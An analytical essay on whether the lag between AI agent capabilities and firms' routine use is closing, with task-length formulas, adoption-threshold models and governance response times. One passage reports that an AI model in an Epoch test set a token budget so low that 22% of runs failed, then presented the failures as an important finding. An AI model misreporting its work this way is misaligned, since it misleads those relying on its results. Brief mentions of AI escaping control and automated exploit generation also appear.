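# Indicators that the adoption lag behind AI agent capabilities is closing

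## What the adoption lag is and how to tell whether it is closing

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent fixing a bug can search the code, write a fix, run the tests and try again if they fail. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, similarly defines an agent as a system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents.

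Agents can already do much more than most organisations use them for. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, workers and institutions, takes time. The adoption lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when it is in routine use at a stated scale. Some writers on AI policy expect this lag to give governments time to prepare. Whether they are right depends partly on how long the lag is, but more on whether it is getting shorter.

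Adoption can be measured by its breadth, the share of firms or people who use agents at all, and by its depth, how much work each of them hands over. It can be broad without being deep. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Yet among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user, measured in tokens, the small units of text in which companies count and bill AI use. OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. It sells the tools and wrote the document to interest governments in partnerships, so it has reason to present the gap as large. The sevenfold figure also compares users with one another, which OpenAI concedes is an imperfect measure of how far users are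 from the limit of what the models can do.

### Where the delay arises

A capability passes through four stages: from the laboratory to public release, from release to a usable product, from product to purchase, and from purchase to routine use. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a coarser division into technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. They attribute some of the disagreement among AI forecasters to people having different stages in mind. In one survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is not a sound estimate of the lag, but the respondents evidently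 expected a long delay after the capability arrives.

During the first stage, only the developer has the capability. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, pointed out in September 2026 that laboratories can use new models internally before anyone else has them. The length of this stage depends partly on safety and security. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause that summer, after a security incident, in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The pause could delay a release, and so lengthen the lag, without any change in customers' behavior.

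After release, a model still needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its sequence of actions. Products add permissions, records and a way for the user to step in. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew smoothly in late 2025, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that model capability was not the only cause, and suggests that product improvements, more ambitious tasks and users' growing trust contributed. If so, the released models were already capable of some of these longer runs before the product supported them and users attempted them.

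The third stage is purchase, which happens once a firm expects an agent to pay for itself after the costs of setting it up, running it, checking its work and correcting its errors. But employees may not use everything their firm buys. Among people who used a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account at least monthly, OpenAI found that 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% reasoning models and 12% search. These employees had not begun the fourth stage for those functions, even though their employers had completed the third.

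### Two definitions

The more familiar definition of the lag is the number of months between the first demonstration of a capability and its use by a stated share of firms. Measuring it requires choosing the capability, the share, the population of firms, and what counts as use. The lag until half of all firms have paid for an agent can be years shorter than the lag until half of all firms delegate hour-long tasks to agents every week.

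This definition is better suited to history than to monitoring, because nobody can calculate the lag until adoption reaches the threshold. Before then there is only a lower bound, which rises by one month every month. Public models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025. If fewer than half of firms routinely delegated such tasks in early December 2026, the lag to that threshold was at least 20 months. That lower bound would be the same whether the threshold was a month or a decade away.

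The second definition measures backwards from the present. The lag is the number of months since the best available models first reached the level of work that firms routinely delegate to agents today. It can be calculated at any date, so an observer can track whether it is rising or falling. The calculation requires a common scale for what agents can do and what firms ask of them, and the obvious candidate is task length.

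### The frontier, measured in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and record how long the successful attempts take. They run the agent six times on each task, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

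Public models now reach a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is faster than METR (2026) reported in January, when it found a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and about every 4.3 months (131 days) since 2023.

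A firm cannot hand over every 27-hour job to a model with a 27-hour horizon. The human times come from people with little prior context, closer to new hires than to experienced employees, and the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Judgment is a particular weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The 27-hour horizon is also measured at 50% success, and few firms would routinely delegate work that fails half the time. METR's horizons at 80% success are shorter but follow a very similar trend, so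 a stricter standard of reliability shortens the horizon much more than it changes the doubling time.

### How the lag changes

Let H be the frontier task length and D the length of task that firms routinely delegate. If H doubles every c months, and has done so steadily, the frontier needed c months for each doubling that now separates it from D. The lag in months is therefore

L = c × log₂(H/D).

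Suppose that D doubles every d months. In one month the frontier gains 1/c doublings and delegated work gains 1/d, so the gap changes by 1/c − 1/d doublings. Multiplying by c turns doublings back into months:

change in L per month = 1 − c/d.

The lag shrinks only when delegated task length doubles faster than frontier task length (d < c). If delegated task length stays constant, the lag grows by one month every month.

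Suppose, for illustration, that c is 3.6 months and that firms routinely delegate tasks one sixteenth as long as those at the frontier, a fraction chosen for easy arithmetic. Their tasks would take about 1 hour 41 minutes, against 27 hours at the frontier. Sixteen is four doublings, so the lag is 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 months. How the lag changes from there depends on d.

| Delegated task length doubles every | Change in lag per month | Lag after one year | Time until firms routinely delegate 27-hour tasks |
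|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | +0.7 months | 22.8 months | 48 months |
| 6 months | +0.4 months | 19.2 months | 24 months |
| 3.6 months | none | 14.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 3 months | −0.2 months | 12.0 months | 12 months |
| 2 months | −0.8 months | 4.8 months | 8 months |

If d is six months, the tasks firms delegate become four times as long in a year, which would count as rapid adoption in any survey. But task length at the frontier grows tenfold in the same year, so the lag grows by almost five months. Evidence that use is increasing therefore cannot by itself show whether the lag is closing.

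The last column, the time until what is possible today becomes routine, matters more to a government than the lag itself. That time is d × log₂(H/D), and it equals the lag only when the two doubling times are equal. A ministry that assumes a 14.4-month lag gives it 14.4 months to prepare has more time than it thinks if d is six months and less if d is two.

A steady c is a simplification. Reading the dates directly, the frontier passed 1 hour 41 minutes somewhere between March 2025, when it stood at about an hour, and August 2025, when METR added GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is 15 to 20 months before the November update, somewhat more than the formula's 14.4, because the frontier was doubling more slowly at the time. (The comparison also runs across two different sets of tasks.)

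The size of the lag is less certain than whether it is growing or shrinking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of lag. A 10% error in the doubling time, c, matters less. With d at six months, the lag would still grow by between 0.34 and 0.46 months per month.

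Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Firms that start with very short tasks may record several quick doublings without giving the model much harder work, and d could rise again once they reach longer tasks.

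### Hard cases

Suppose first that frontier progress stops while delegated task length keeps doubling every six months. The gap of four doublings closes in 24 months, even though adoption has not sped up. Converting the gap to months at the old rate of 3.6 months per doubling gives a lag that shrinks by 0.6 months every month. The age of the matching frontier instead rises to 24 months, because firms are still working through levels the frontier passed before it stopped, and then drops to zero when they catch up. Both measures of the lag mix the pace of research with the pace of adoption. Only d describes adoption alone, so reports should give it separately alongside any figure for the lag.

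A different problem arises when many firms buy agents but few delegate much to them. Suppose 20 firms delegate two-hour tasks, and 60 new firms start delegating five-minute ones. Breadth has quadrupled and median depth among users has fallen from two hours to five minutes, although no firm has cut back. Under the first definition, with purchase counted as use, the lag would seem to be closing fast. Spending records and business surveys mostly measure this kind of breadth. Something similar may have happened in Claude Code, where the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at around 45 seconds through months of rapid growth. Anthropic attributes that stability to the inflow of inexperienced users.

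The opposite case is a handful of firms that delegate almost everything. OpenAI's research staff come close. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI calculated, they were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human labour. Even there, the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A lag defined by the median firm would miss such organisations, but if they are large or build AI, they could affect the economy long before the median firm changes. The definition therefore has to specify which firms it covers, and the lag is worth calculating for the leading firms as well as the typical one.

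Task length also leaves out volume. A firm that passes 10,000 short customer queries a day to agents has delegated a lot of work, but its D is only a few minutes. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same rule must apply to delegated work for the two sides of the formula to match. Measuring depth therefore requires counting tasks as well as recording their length.

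### Proxies for delegated task length

Nobody measures the task length that firms routinely delegate. METR supplies H and c, but D and d have no equivalent source, so every indicator of the lag is a proxy.

One possible indicator is the length of the longest stretches of work in Claude Code. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, a doubling in three to four months, which is about the frontier's own pace. It then fell to about 42 minutes as the number of users doubled. Anthropic compared this with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concluded that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, but warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Claude Code figure measures how long an agent runs, while METR's measures how long the work takes a human. If the agent worked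 at four times human speed, for example, 42 minutes would cover nearly three hours of human work, and much of the apparent gap would disappear for these extreme cases. The gap would remain for the median turn, which would cover three minutes of human work at that speed.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to estimate how long its researchers' delegated tasks would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the results exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised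 area. These users build the models and have colleagues who can fix the tools, so their figures are probably well above those of an ordinary firm. Part of the measured lag may also be capability that does not yet exist. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can manage in real work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met an employee's standard.

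Outside the laboratories, the evidence is thinner. The research group Epoch AI tracks opinion polls, the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American panellists and acknowledgements of AI in scientific papers. Even so, its *AI adoption and use* describes reliable data on who uses AI, and how, as scarce. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect signals at high frequency instead of waiting for a definitive one. That seems right here, although a closing lag will take time to show. If d were 3 months and c 3.6, delegated task length would gain only about 26% on the frontier in half a year and 59% in a full year. A change in who answers a survey, or in who uses a product, could easily hide a 26% gain.

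## Why the lag might give governments time, and what that argument assumes

People who expect the adoption lag to help governments often argue that agents are improving quickly but firms will take years to adopt them, so governments have years to prepare. This argument has four premises.

1. Serious effects on society require wide deployment.
2. Deployment is slow for reasons that better models do not remove, such as legal review, staff training and old software.
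3. Governments and other institutions use the delay to prepare.
4. The delay lasts longer than the governance response time, which is the time an institution needs to notice a change, decide on a measure and put it into effect.

The argument holds only if all four assumptions are true. For example, even a ten-year delay won't help a legislature that ignores it.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest defence of the claims about deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish invention (new AI methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods) and diffusion, and argue that each has speed limits. Because they think AI's benefits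 and risks both come mainly from deployment, they expect its effects to be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

The proposed limits on invention include computing costs and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. Frontier models have improved so much since 2025 that these limits now look weak, but the rest of the argument does not depend on them.

They argue that innovation is slow where developers have to learn from real use and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a board-game program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so each sector,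 and sometimes each firm, may have to go through the loop separately.

Their evidence on diffusion is strongest for safety-critical work. In earlier research they compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as scoring criminal risk. Most still used simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, shows why institutions are cautious. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which isn't known when a prediction would be useful.

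Outside such areas, Narayanan and Kapoor point to how little people used the tools. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates early adoption from adaptation and gives individuals who build simple apps as an example of early adoption.

All this evidence comes from tools older than today's agents. The sepsis case explains why a hospital would hesitate to trust an opaque model with patients, and that reason could still apply several model generations from now. It matters less for office work, where an employee can read a draft before sending it.

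Critics of the essay have pointed to how quickly chatbots spread. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that integration takes time even when access is instant, according to daily.dev's summary of their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They also said they had trouble finding middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how technology affects society. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The point about slow integration does not answer this objection. The first few years of adoption would look much the same to a government whether or not AI went on to behave like earlier technologies.

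Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to start now on monitoring how people use AI, requiring reports of failures and protecting whistleblowers. They acknowledge that safety regulation could come too late if people very rapidly adopted AI for consequential tasks. They had seen no such case by 2025, but they called the adoption rate "a key metric to track". According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

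### Adaptation buffers

Besides the adoption lag, a second delay might give governments time. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer ends once attackers can get the capability by downloading a model, even if ordinary organizations have not adopted agents. A hospital, for example, may take ten years to do so.

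Toner expects every buffer to end because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Controls on the most expensive systems can keep working as costs fall, since the frontier keeps moving, but controls on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to cover more people each year.

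For cybersecurity, the buffer is now about half a year. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That is an average over many skills, so the buffer for a particular attack could be longer or shorter. Theft can also end the buffer early. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after researchers could first request access.

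Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having developers delay open releases of new capabilities and by improving forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. The preparations she describes are large undertakings, such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She warns that a buffer may be too short for them, especially if several threats arrive together. She limits the idea to misuse, and is less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

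Bernardi and colleagues provide a framework for sorting such preparations. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. By diffusion they mean that the capability becomes available to users, which is closer to the end of Toner's buffer than to routine use. In their causal chain, diffusion leads to harmful use, then to an initial harm, then to the wider impact. Society can intervene before each of these last three stages by making the harmful use harder, defending against it, or limiting the damage.

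Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and limit how many employees have access to sensitive files. It can also place false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot rely on what they steal.

These measures have different deadlines. Hiding the contact details helps only if the company does it before the attacker collects them, but a compensation scheme can still help victims if a government sets it up after the first attacks. A government with six months might therefore do better to finish a modest remedy than to be halfway through an ambitious preventive programme when the buffer ends.

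### Harm without wide adoption

Cybersecurity already gives reason to doubt that serious effects require wide deployment. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. The model produced one-click attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A competent attacker with that budget could harm many people even while almost no firm uses agents for anything important.

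Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model, in email filters, browser protections and faster repair of vulnerabilities. For this reason, they want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI. But if attackers take up a new capability within weeks while hospitals or water companies take years, the lag leaves those defenders exposed.

AI companies' use of their own models, which can begin before release, is another exception. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By August, OpenAI's researchers were running about three days of agent work for each day of human labour, according to the company's figures. If this work produces better models sooner, AI capabilities will advance faster even if adoption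 elsewhere doesn't change. Business surveys would miss this internal use entirely, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* offers one way to track it by listing more than sixty AI research tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually, and think that faster invention would still have to pass through slow innovation and diffusion. That is a reasonable argument about effects on the wider economy, but it is weaker if the danger comes from the models themselves. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning the possibility that an AI system works against its developer's intentions on a disastrous scale. This is partly because they expect organisations to demand reliable performance in less important settings before giving a system consequential work. But AI research is consequential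 work, and agents are already doing a lot of it.

Accidents can also happen in testing, before a model has any customers. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to give it hacking tools and something to attack. If someone connects the test environment to the internet by mistake, the model can reach real systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military use.

The premise is much stronger for effects that depend on scale. Agents cannot displace most of an occupation, or change how a country's courts and benefit offices work, until many organisations use them routinely, so the adoption lag is the right thing to measure for these effects.

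### How much of the delay is missing capability

Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* includes an argument about whether better models would shorten the delay. Patel, a podcaster, suggested that blaming slow diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse for things the models cannot do. Employers hire people, and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages, even though a new employee may need months to become useful and may prove a bad choice. A model can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once a firm has vetted one copy it can use as many as it likes. Patel argued that if models could really do the work, firms would find them easier to take on than people.

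Amodei replied that diffusion is a real but fairly loose constraint, and he described the result as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". A developer can start using Claude Code immediately, but large enterprises adopt it many months later than start-ups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives have to justify the spending and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Even so, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and some customers were taking shortcuts in their own procurement processes.

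Amodei was describing his own customers, and he has an interest in making their adoption sound rapid. His caution is more credible because his company's money was at stake. He said he could not buy enough computing power for tenfold growth to continue through 2027, because being wrong by a single year could bankrupt the company. He thought AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" might take one or two years, or at the very most five, to bring in trillions of dollars. Patel's comparison leaves out how much practice firms have at employing people. Firms have standard contracts, references and settled rules about who is liable for an employee's mistakes, and they are still working out the equivalents for agents.

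Both also described work that needed better models. Patel still paid people to pick the best clips from his transcripts, because models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" and he could not coach them to improve as he could an employee. Amodei said models' unreliable use of ordinary computer screens was holding back deployment. Scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but he thought models still had to reach a certain level of reliability.

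Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), one researcher gave agents several of his regular tasks. The agents failed them all, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In the autumn, his colleagues extended the trial to 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded six models by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

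A score of 65% was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employer who has to catch mistakes like that saves much less than you would expect from the score. The obstacle here was the quality of the work, rather than a legal department or an old database.

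These are small tests at a single organisation with demanding standards and an unusual kind of work, but they suggest how quickly this part of the delay can disappear. Hong and colleagues removed one chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. New releases do not always have that effect. When Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November, all six still fell short of the employee standard.

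If an employee still has to check and repair everything a model produces, a firm gains little as the model improves from 65% to 95% of the required standard. Once the model reliably meets the standard, the firm can hand over the task. Adoption may therefore stay flat through years of steady improvement and then rise after a single release. Epoch could act immediately because its staff already had the models and the authority to use them. A bank would still have to go through its approvals, but it may already have done so for an earlier model and a simpler task.

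Outsiders may find it hard to judge how close the next such step is. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### Whether institutions use the time

Regulators have sometimes made good use of the time that slow adoption gives them. Self-driving cars spent years in limited trials, during which American regulators set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, fell behind the more careful Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. But regulators were slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, even though these had been in use for years. Narayanan and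 Kapoor think this is partly because a car crash has an obvious cause, while researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds do.

Agents doing office work may resemble social media in this respect. An agent could reject valid insurance claims for a long time before anyone notices, and a slow decline in junior hiring has many possible explanations. Slow adoption also keeps the harms small at first, which weakens the political case for acting early.

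American state legislatures considered about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens, but the ability to check what companies say about their models has lagged behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued in April that British and American government testers might be unable to verify whether a new model was safe, and that companies had no obligation to listen to them. A statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that society may need the option to slow development as AI companies approach automating their own research, but that the tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI as a whole do not yet exist.

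Some government action shortens the lag. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued rules for small drones that ended legal uncertainty, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. Clear rules on liability for AI agents could have the same effect. Faster adoption may be good, but a ministry that plans its other measures around the current pace should expect its own rules to change it.

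### How much warning a response needs

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented example of a slow response. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine those developers, more than five years after the proposal. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew lawmakers' attention to such models, and the date set for fines was 44 months later, even though lawmakers already had a draft law.

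California was quicker. In January 2025, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill that Wiener introduced in February 2024. The response took 23 months, counting from that first bill.

A regulator with existing powers can act much faster. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. About five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far. It already had authority over the exchanges, and everyone involved had just seen the damage.

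Whether adoption is slower than these responses depends on how adoption is measured. Measured by number of users, it was faster than the European response. In August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, and the EU needed more than twice that long to reach the point of imposing fines. Anthropic's revenue also grew from almost nothing to about $10 billion a year in three years. Measured by working hours, though, use was still very small in 2024, so the law had a good chance of taking effect before use became heavy.

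A rough calculation shows how early a government has to begin. Let S be the level of adoption at which the effects become serious, and suppose that adoption doubles every d months. When adoption stands at a lower level x, the time left is d × log₂(S/x). A response that takes R months will be ready in time only if

d × log₂(S/x) > R, and therefore x < S × 2^(−R/d).

The table gives the highest level at which each response could begin, as a percentage of S.

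| Length of response | Adoption doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (circuit breakers) | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| 12 months (SB 53) | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 23 months (SB 53, from the first bill) | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 44 months (AI Act, from ChatGPT to fines) | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

Suppose the effects become serious when agents do 20% of the work in an occupation, and that their share doubles every six months. A 12-month response has to start by the time they do 5% of the work, which a decent survey could detect. A 44-month response has to start at about 0.12%, which no survey could tell apart from zero. (Adoption cannot keep doubling as it approaches 100%, so the formula suits only the early part of the curve.)

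Uncertainty about the current level of adoption could use up much of the time a government has. Generative AI accounted for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of American working hours, a sevenfold range, or 2.8 doublings. If adoption doubles every six months, a government that should begin now at the high estimate could wait about 17 months at the low one. A change in the doubling time is as serious. A government that needs 23 months to respond might wait until the last safe moment, assuming that adoption doubles every 12 months. If a new model then cuts the doubling time to six months, the government has only 11.5 months left.

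By the same reasoning, to be useful, an indicator of a closing lag must first move clearly before serious effects arrive, by longer than the governance response time. That response time includes the weeks or months before anyone publishes the data and the time officials take to become convinced that the movement is real. An indicator that gives 12 months' warning would be useful to a regulator that can act under existing powers but nearly useless to one that needs a new treaty.

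Governments can meet the standard by finding earlier indicators or by responding faster. For example, if a law already gives a regulator emergency powers, the only step left is deciding to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would object if those powers restricted people's freedom based on a disputed forecast. Their objection is weaker against measures that would help however quickly adoption happens, such as incident reporting and better cyberdefence, and governments can reasonably start those on weak evidence. They will want stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, and that evidence usually comes later, so responding quickly matters most for those measures.

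## Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth

The costs and savings that determine whether a firm profits from using an agent can change for years while adoption figures barely move, so they are the obvious candidates for early indicators.

### When an agent pays for one firm

A firm gains by handing a type of task to an agent if

N(qw − m − s − ud) > F/T.

In the adoption condition, the left side is what the firm gains each year from using the agent, and the right side is the part of the set-up cost it has to recover each year. The table explains the terms and gives values for an invented firm that processes insurance claims.

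| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Tasks a year | 10,000 |
| q | Share of tasks the agent completes successfully | 0.9 |
| w | Labour cost saved by each success | $20 |
| m | Running cost per task | $1 |
| s | Cost of checking each task | $6 |
| u | Share of tasks with an error that nobody catches | 0.02 |
| d | Loss from each such error | $300 |
| F | Integration cost | $200,000 |
| T | Years over which the firm wants to recover F | 2 |

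On average, each task saves $18 of labour and costs $13: $1 to run, $6 to check and $6 in expected losses from errors. The firm would gain $5 a task, or $50,000 a year. It needs $100,000, so it does not adopt.

| Change | Yearly gain | Required gain | Does the firm adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Running cost halves | $55,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Checking cost halves | $80,000 | $100,000 | No |
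| Undetected errors halve | $80,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Checking cost and undetected errors both halve | $110,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Integration cost halves | $50,000 | $50,000 | Breaks even |

Even free computing would raise the gain to only $60,000. For a firm like this one, the costs of checking, undetected errors and integration are better indicators than the price of tokens. Running costs matter more for long tasks that use a lot of computing, such as those that OpenAI's researchers delegate.

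Doubling the recovery period, T, to four years would have the same effect as halving the integration cost. Rapid progress in AI could shorten T if firms expect to rebuild their integration for each new generation of agents.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, derive a similar rule. In their model, a firm uses AI for a task when computing, review and correction cost less than having a person do the work. If reviewing and correcting the AI's output takes as long as doing the task by hand, no computing price is low enough to make AI worthwhile. Their main model assumes that the necessary infrastructure is already in place, but they note that a firm facing an integration cost would also need enough discounted savings to cover it. F/T is a simpler version that ignores interest. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, use much the same formula,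 except that every failure causes a loss. In the condition above, when a checker catches a failure, the firm loses only the labour it would have saved.

In practice the terms change together. In the example, the agent fails on 10% of tasks and checkers catch four fifths of those failures. If the agent becomes more reliable and checkers keep catching four fifths, the firm breaks even at a success rate of 96.25%. Above 97.5%, the errors that checking prevents are worth less than the $6 it costs, so the firm does better to stop checking. Each extra percentage point of reliability is worth $8,000 a year below that threshold and $32,000 above it, because without checking, every failure the agent avoids would have gone uncaught. Before it stopped checking, the firm would need good evidence that the success rate was that high, and collecting that evidence also costs money.

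### From one firm to many

The example firm will adopt once its combined cost of checking and errors falls from $12 a task to below $7. Other firms break even at different points because they pay different wages, handle different volumes of work and run different software. Economists call models based on such differences threshold or probit models.

The next table assumes that the combined cost falls by $1 a year for everyone. It also assumes that break-even points are normally distributed, with a mean of $7 in both industries and a standard deviation of $1 in one and $3 in the other.

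| Year | Combined cost per task | Adopters, thresholds bunched | Adopters, thresholds spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | $10 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 3 | $9 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | $8 | 16% | 37% |
| 5 | $7 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | $6 | 84% | 63% |
| 7 | $5 | 98% | 75% |

In the industry with bunched thresholds, adoption rises from 2% to 84% in three years, although costs fall no faster than before. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again once few firms are left to adopt. Thresholds are likely to be bunched where firms do similar work, pay similar wages and buy software from the same suppliers.

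Adoption thresholds differ partly because firms differ in size. According to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021), if there were no fixed cost, every producer would adopt a profitable technology immediately. With a fixed cost, the largest adopt first because they can spread it over more output. At the original values, a claims firm needs 20,000 tasks a year to break even on adoption. Halving both checking costs and undetected errors cuts that to about 9,100, so adoption becomes worthwhile for every firm between those sizes at once.

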